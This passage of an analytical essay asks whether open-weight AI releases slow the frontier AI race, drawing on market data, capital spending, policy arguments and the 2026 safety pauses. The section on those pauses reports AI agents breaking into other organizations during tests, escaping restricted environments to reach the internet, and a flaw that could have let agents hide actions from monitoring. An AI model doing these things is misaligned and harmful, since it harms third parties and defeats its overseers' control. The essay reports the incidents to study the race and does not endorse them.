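| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM-5.2 | No data | −35.1% |

The broad market fell by the same amount each time, but different companies suffered the most. According to Taboga, R1 made investors expect AI to need fewer chips, while K3 gave buyers one more supplier of a frontier-level model. That hurt Zhipu and MiniMax most because they sold similar models and had little other business. Alibaba also makes open models, but it has a cloud business and many customers.

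Investors seem to have expected smaller losses at the leading American developers. Futures contracts linked to OpenAI's value fell 5.0% and those linked to Anthropic's fell 1.8%. Both trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where low trading volumes can make prices unreliable.

These reactions support the idea that open models reduce some companies' profits, but they don't suggest that investors expected a calmer race. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported that shares in SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, rose by as much as 5.4% after K3 because investors expected that fiercer competition between developers would increase spending on infrastructure.

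Taboga warns against reading the figures as the effect of either model. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, chip shares were already under pressure and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga didn't estimate how shares would have moved without the releases, and other news may have hidden part of their effect or exaggerated it. Mint reported that a major chip index fell 10% in the week of K3's release, more than the SOX lost in Taboga's window, so part of the decline probably came before K3.

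The two 1.5% falls are less alike than they look, because the windows also differ in length. The R1 figures cover one trading day, since 24 January 2025 was a Friday, while the K3 figures cover two.

### Capital spending

Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 were betting that its customers would spend less. Four of its biggest customers, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times and reported by Tom's Hardware. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more.

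Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how their plans for 2026 changed.

| Planned spending for 2026, in billions | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 | $220 | $220 |
| Alphabet | $175–185 | $195–205 | $195–205 |
| Meta | $115–135 | $130–145 | $135–145 |
| Microsoft | Over $140 (estimate) | $175 | $170 |
| Total | Over $640 | $720–745 | $720–740 |

K3's release had no visible effect on the companies' spending plans. Before the release, they expected to spend about $725 billion, and three months after it they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered capacity late.

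From July to September, the four companies spent over $210 billion, a record and 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald notes that this quarter's spending equalled 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies they spent about $250 billion that year. Their spending therefore rose roughly 60% in 2025, the year R1 was released.

Developers are running out of spare cash. Their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $496.7 billion, against $498 billion of cash from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on the Turkish site hisse.net. A year earlier, the companies had $144.3 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same period of 2026. Alphabet also borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter,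 and its shares fell about 11% after it announced its results, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

Even so, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them that year, unless developers seriously slow the pace of AI.

Capital spending is still an imperfect measure of racing. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud business. Much of the rest pays for capacity that Amazon rents to customers, including AI developers.

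Anthropic, one of the largest developers, has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is almost 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, though its revenue has grown quickly since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists some of the deals, including up to $120.5 billion for computing power from SpaceXAI by 2029. Anthropic owes most of this money regardless of how its business does. If open models reduced its profits, it would still have the chips and little reason to leave them idle.

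### Why spending kept rising

Cheaper AI may have increased demand. Yeni Şafak reports Morningstar data in which the price of processing text with AI fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. At that price, customers have to use 34 times as much AI to keep total spending level. Traffic on OpenRouter grew 109-fold between January 2025 and July 2026. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but its growth suggests how spending could rise while prices fell. Taboga gives a precedent from the 1990s, when free web-server software helped the commercial internet grow and so created customers for paid databases and cloud computing.

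Sales figures fit this explanation. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit roughly tripled. But growing demand for existing models explains only why companies would build more data centres, not why developers keep training better models so quickly.

Developers may keep releasing new models because customers still pay a premium for the best ones. Vercel, a platform for software developers, said open models processed more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money Vercel's customers spent on AI. In Anthropic's latest quarter, more than 80% of revenue came from models less than six months old. A developer that earns so much from new models has a strong reason to keep releasing them, although some customers would probably have stayed with the old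 models if Anthropic hadn't replaced them.

Taboga offers a reason why the premium might last on long tasks. Suppose a rival trains its model to imitate a closed one, and at each step the copy has a probability ε of doing something the original wouldn't. Over *T* steps, the probability of at least one such mistake is 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*. If ε is 1%, this is about 10% for a task of 10 steps but 63% for one of 100. The copy wasn't trained on examples of the original recovering from such mistakes, so it may be unable to recover from them. Developers also hide their models' detailed reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. But Taboga doesn't consider this decisive, and K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. Either Moonshot didn't rely much on imitation, or imitation works better than the formula suggests.

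Not every developer pays more for a closed model. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and the company cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. At 45% growth a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

Losing customers could make a developer work harder on its next model, as the escape competition effect predicts. Anthropic's prospectus, which describes its business to potential shareholders, gives some support for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. However, those rivals include OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic would probably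 want to automate its research even if open models didn't exist.

There is less evidence that developers are racing for a strategic prize. Fitzgerald found that Amazon and Google never mentioned superintelligence when they discussed their results in October. They justified their spending by citing customer demand. That fits a commercial race, but executives have good reason to emphasize profit when talking to shareholders.

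The most useful evidence would be how each developer divided its computing power between research and serving customers before and after a strong open release. If demand explains the growth in spending, most of the extra power should have gone to serving customers. If developers were trying to escape competition, research should have grown most at the companies that open models hurt most. If developers were pursuing the premium, research should have concentrated on work where open models are weakest, even at developers that hadn't lost much business. A strategic motive would be clearest if a developer kept expanding its research after the commercial return had disappeared, especially with government money. Developers publish too little about their computing budgets for outsiders to run these tests.

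We also can't tell from rising spending what would have happened without open models. The four big companies' planned spending for 2026 rose 77% to $725 billion. If they would have planned to spend $900 billion had R1 and K3 never existed, open models reduced the total by about a fifth. If they would have planned only $600 billion, open models increased it by about a fifth.

The companies' steady plans after K3 are somewhat better evidence, because they can be compared with what the companies intended before the release. But companies order chips and buildings long in advance, so they could hardly have changed their plans much by the end of the year. Their budgets for 2027 and 2028 will be more informative. Even a fall in spending then wouldn't clearly support the slowdown premise, because the companies might just have run short of cash.

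### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down in the summer of 2026 for security reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the same day Moonshot unveiled its open model K3, so the dates alone could make the slowdown look like a response to K3.

Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this form of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models broke into three organizations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and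 paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The next day, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules therefore required stronger safeguards. The company began releasing Astra two days later.

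On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October.

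The fixes may not have been complete. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs.

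Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

These pauses are better evidence of developers slowing down than anything that followed R1 or K3. In each case, the company had learned that continuing was more dangerous than it had thought. The reward for building the best model had not shrunk, and OpenAI resumed training once it had repaired its security, without waiting for the market to change. Profit may still have played a part, since a company whose models attack other businesses could lose customers or face lawsuits.

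The pauses were also short and narrow. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and the record $210 billion of capital spending came in the same three months. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but won't slow frontier development on its own. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that Anthropic says new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

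On 17 November, less than seven weeks after resuming training, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Sol, now OpenAI's model for everyday use, costs $2 for input and $10 for output. Sol's prices are a third lower than K3's were at launch, and at least 60% lower than what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

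## Whether the competition moves to adoption

If AI's value comes from adoption, companies and governments have a reason to compete over adoption. A developer that accepts it can't stay ahead for long might still hurry to get its model into hospitals and ministries before a rival does. Slow diffusion would then change what people race for without ending the race. Jeffrey Ding's theory of how countries gain from technology supports the adoption premise. In a 2025 paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he wanted America to change races rather than stop racing.

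### A race for users

In *Diffuse and Democratize*, Masoud (2026), a student fellow at Georgetown University, argues that countries will compete over whose "stack" the rest of the world depends on. The stack includes chips, cloud services, models and technical standards. China offers many of these parts as a package, with training and loans.

Open models can help a country win users. Masoud cites RAND's estimate that China's share of the global market for language models rose from about 3% to about 13% after DeepSeek released R1. The largest gains came in developing countries and in countries with closer ties to China. Alvin Graylin writes for Asia Society that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them.

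Early sales matter in this contest because a government that has built its tax system on one company's cloud won't easily switch to another. A short technical lead matters less. Suppose each country chooses a supplier once every ten years, and the choices are spread evenly over time. A company that is six months ahead would have the better model for only 5% of those decisions, while price, loans and reliability would matter in all of them. The lead would matter more if early choices influenced later ones, for example because programmers prefer to build on whatever is already popular.

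Graylin welcomes competition over adoption. He distinguishes competition in innovation and between platforms, which can have many winners, from a race to a finish line and from an arms race, which depends on secrecy. He thinks America is mostly running the finish-line race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms. He compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In his comparison, America is chasing the stag (superintelligence) alone, while China collects hares, the ordinary gains from using AI. He wants both countries to pursue those ordinary gains first and superintelligence together later.

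Competition over adoption would make the AI race calmer if it drew money and talent away from building more advanced models. But a developer can pursue both, and customers who adopt its current model help pay for the next one.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School, University of Cambridge, 2026) questions whether most countries are in a race at all. The leading companies are fighting for market share, and people mistake that for a fight between nations. A country such as Britain or Vietnam gains little by choosing a side. It does better by finding a useful place in the supply chain and reducing its dependence on any one foreign company, partly by supporting open models.

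Open models could reduce what a country gains by winning a contest over adoption, because a ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it if relations with the maker's country worsen. The ministry would still need chips, and Masoud cites an estimate that one company controls about 80% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on arms races

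Narayanan and Kapoor think arms races are possible even if adoption is slow. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define an AI arms race as competitors deploying increasingly powerful AI without enough oversight and control. They worry about this more than about competition to develop new methods, because reckless companies could drive out careful ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard sacrificing safety to compete as an old problem. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all did it before regulation made them bear more of the cost of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI races to vary by industry too, so they want each industry's regulators to deal with the race in that industry. The regulators could inspect companies, make them liable for harm or require clearer labels.

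Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as an encouraging example. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. But a handful of companies is a small sample, and Waymo had Alphabet's money.

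Social media is their discouraging example. TikTok put pressure on its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. Harm from a social media feed is much harder to trace to a company than a car crash is, and researchers still disagree about it. Industry-by-industry regulation therefore looks most promising for uses of AI whose failures are easy to see and to blame on someone.

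Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race in this way, because a country that adopts unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and fear of accidents at home turned the public in many countries against the stations.

The attack on Hugging Face weakens this argument, because OpenAI's agents could have broken into a company in another country instead. Software accidents can cross borders more easily than most industrial ones.

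The comparison also leaves out military AI and cyberattacks on other countries, which account for much of the strategic advantage at stake. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites Paul Scharre's view that military competition over AI is closer to an ordinary security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Arms races are most dangerous between existing rivals such as America and China, though they don't reliably cause wars.

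### Whether countries are rushing to adopt

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that talk of a race between America and China had focused on inventing models, and that they had seen no "corresponding rush to adopt AI haphazardly". They accepted that a government might one day tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad, but had seen no sign of this.

Since then, companies and governments have begun to talk more about adoption. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, a group of American technology companies declared that "America wins the AI era by diffusing it" into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. China's AI+ Initiative also focuses on using AI. The Bennett School finds that many governments want more AI in public services and private firms, but give too little attention to the other investments that would make it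 useful.

Evidence of actual haste is harder to find. Only about a fifth of American firms use AI, and the share is rising slowly. The American armed forces don't seem to be rushing either. According to Graylin, they can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work. He cites reports that they planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude because they couldn't approve newer models quickly enough.

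Narayanan and Kapoor mention two careless deployments in the same essay. New York City launched a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used AI in ways they call dubious. But neither case shows that a government took risks to beat China.

So their observation about haphazard adoption still seems broadly right in late 2026, although the evidence is patchy and includes little on classified or Chinese systems. The new emphasis on adoption could make it less true. Graylin calls slow military approval a structural disadvantage, since Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays. An official who thinks the winner will be whoever deploys AI fastest may see testing as lost time. Pressure to cut corners would then move from the companies that build AI to the agencies that use it.

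### What advocates of open models want

The industry letter came eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, 25 firms signed it at first, while Washington was considering tighter controls on AI. NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?* points out that the letter presents open models as a matter of American competitiveness and doesn't mention Moonshot or China.

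Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the first list of signatories. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic doesn't appear on the longer list Microsoft published. By 3 August, more than 270 organizations had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

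The signatories write that open weights "create rivalry" between model developers and between suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. They expect this rivalry to lower costs, spread the gains and speed up innovation. Lower costs and wider gains fit the open-model premise, but faster innovation contradicts the slowdown premise. The signatories also suggest using cheap models for everyday work and saving the most powerful ones for the hardest problems, which would leave a market for frontier models.

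Many signatories would profit from this. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. OpenAI's support is more surprising, since it mostly sells closed models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted America to win with both open and closed models, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

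Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) is even more explicit about wanting America to win. It opposes a ban on Chinese open models and says America's best response to foreign competition is to "innovate faster". It argues that a ban would reduce the incentive to do so, just as high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars raised prices and reduced innovation. This argument is close to the escape competition effect, since cheap foreign models would push American companies to work harder. Brookings also fears that America could lose the lead in open models to other countries, which makes open models another area in which countries race.

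Masoud mentions open models only briefly, as a way for smaller countries to get advanced AI quickly if it proves easy to copy. Masoud mainly proposes that Washington help its partners adopt American technology, with shared computing power and loans from the US International Development Finance Corporation, which already had about $43.4 billion in loans and other commitments in 2025.

All of these three want America to win the race, and none expects open models to calm it. But their motives don't determine what open models will do. A company could publish a model to beat its rivals and still end up removing the profit everyone was competing for.

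### Releasing a model to slow a race

A developer or government that wanted to slow the race with an open release would have to weigh the profits leading developers would lose against the help the release would give everyone behind them.

In a hypothetical race, a leader plans to spend $10 billion on its next model and two followers plan to spend $3 billion each. A new open model reduces the leader's expected profit, so the leader cuts its budget to $8 billion, and total spending falls from $16 billion to $14 billion. But each follower can now start from the open model and skip work that would have cost $2 billion. If the followers keep their budgets, the three companies together do work that would have cost $18 billion without the open model.

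In this example, the leader would advance more slowly but have closer rivals. Whether that counts as calming the race depends on how the leader and its rivals respond. If the leader restored its original budget for fear of being overtaken, the release would only have sped up the followers.

This kind of help already happens. Graylin reports that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model by adapting Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. He expects most Chinese advances to flow quickly into American models because Chinese companies publish so much. An American release would help Chinese companies in the same way. Followers would also include newcomers, and more competitors can cancel the effect of a smaller prize.

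Hostility between two countries also limits how much one government can calm the other by releasing an open model. In *International Races for Risky Technologies*, two states' willingness to cut corners depends partly on how hostile they are to each other. An open model can change what each state knows, but it doesn't make them trust each other.

The developer can choose what to publish, but the choices that hurt the leaders' profits most also tend to help followers most.

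| What the developer publishes | Leaders' profits | Help to followers | Added risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model weaker than existing open ones | Little change | Little | Little |
| The best open model so far, weights only | Lower, mainly on work it does well enough | A better starting point | Higher |
| The same model with its training methods | Lower, and new rivals may reduce them further | A starting point and a guide to building the next model | Higher, and harder to limit later |

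A developer could try to avoid this pattern by publishing a small model that does one profitable job well, such as customer service, but wouldn't help much in building a frontier model. Such a model would help followers less and be harder to misuse. But it would reduce the leaders' profits only from that job, and they might respond by focusing on harder work, where the frontier race is fiercest.

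A government can slow developers more directly, for example by limiting how fast they may proceed or making them pay for the harm they cause. An open release is a weak tool for this purpose, even when it reduces profits as intended, because every company can still choose how to respond.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor support open models for a different reason. They want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They think too many organizations already know how to build capable models for nonproliferation to work.

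They also think it would be dangerous if it did work. When many products depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, as when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. And if only a few companies could build advanced models, only their own researchers would have the access needed to study the models' safety properly.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to Thompson, who had argued that AI's new and unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action, including keeping some products off the market. They answer that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no such bottleneck. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so restricting closed models would delay the spread of their capabilities by a few months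 at most. An effective policy would also have to restrict open models, and perhaps even what researchers may publish.

They would rather screen orders for synthetic biological material more carefully and pay people to find flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids. They cite automatic tools for finding software flaws as a precedent. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems.

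Hugging Face's experience in July gives their case some support. Brookings reports that the company first tried to use Claude models to investigate the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. The company then used a version of Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened. This shows that open models can be valuable to defenders, but not that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn published Firefox fixes into attacks is evidence against their case.

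Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption does not protect against misuse. They also admit that governments have done too little to build resilience, which is a problem for anyone who wants to publish a powerful model now.

A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it well. Suppose they repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. A four-month delay lets them repair about a third before attackers get the model. At 30% a month, they would repair about three-quarters. Delay and resilience therefore work better together than either does alone. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, saying that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

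The main objection to open release is that nobody can take it back. Even the industry letter's signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice strengthens this objection. They list open releases among the measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government can do that only for models that people have not yet downloaded.

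This makes waiting valuable. Suppose a release would do 10 units of good if the model is safe and 90 units of harm if it isn't, and there is a 5% chance that it isn't. Releasing it now has an average value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5. Suppose also that six months of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 8. The average value of waiting is 0.95 × 8, or 7.6, because the developer can withhold the model if it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities like that 5% because no similar past events exist to base them on, but that uncertainty is also a reason to keep the option of withholding the model.

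Delaying the release of an open model prevents little misuse if a similar one is already available, but releasing it would then also do little to reduce the leaders' profits. A release could slow the race most when the model can do something no earlier open model could, which is also when people know least about how others might misuse it.
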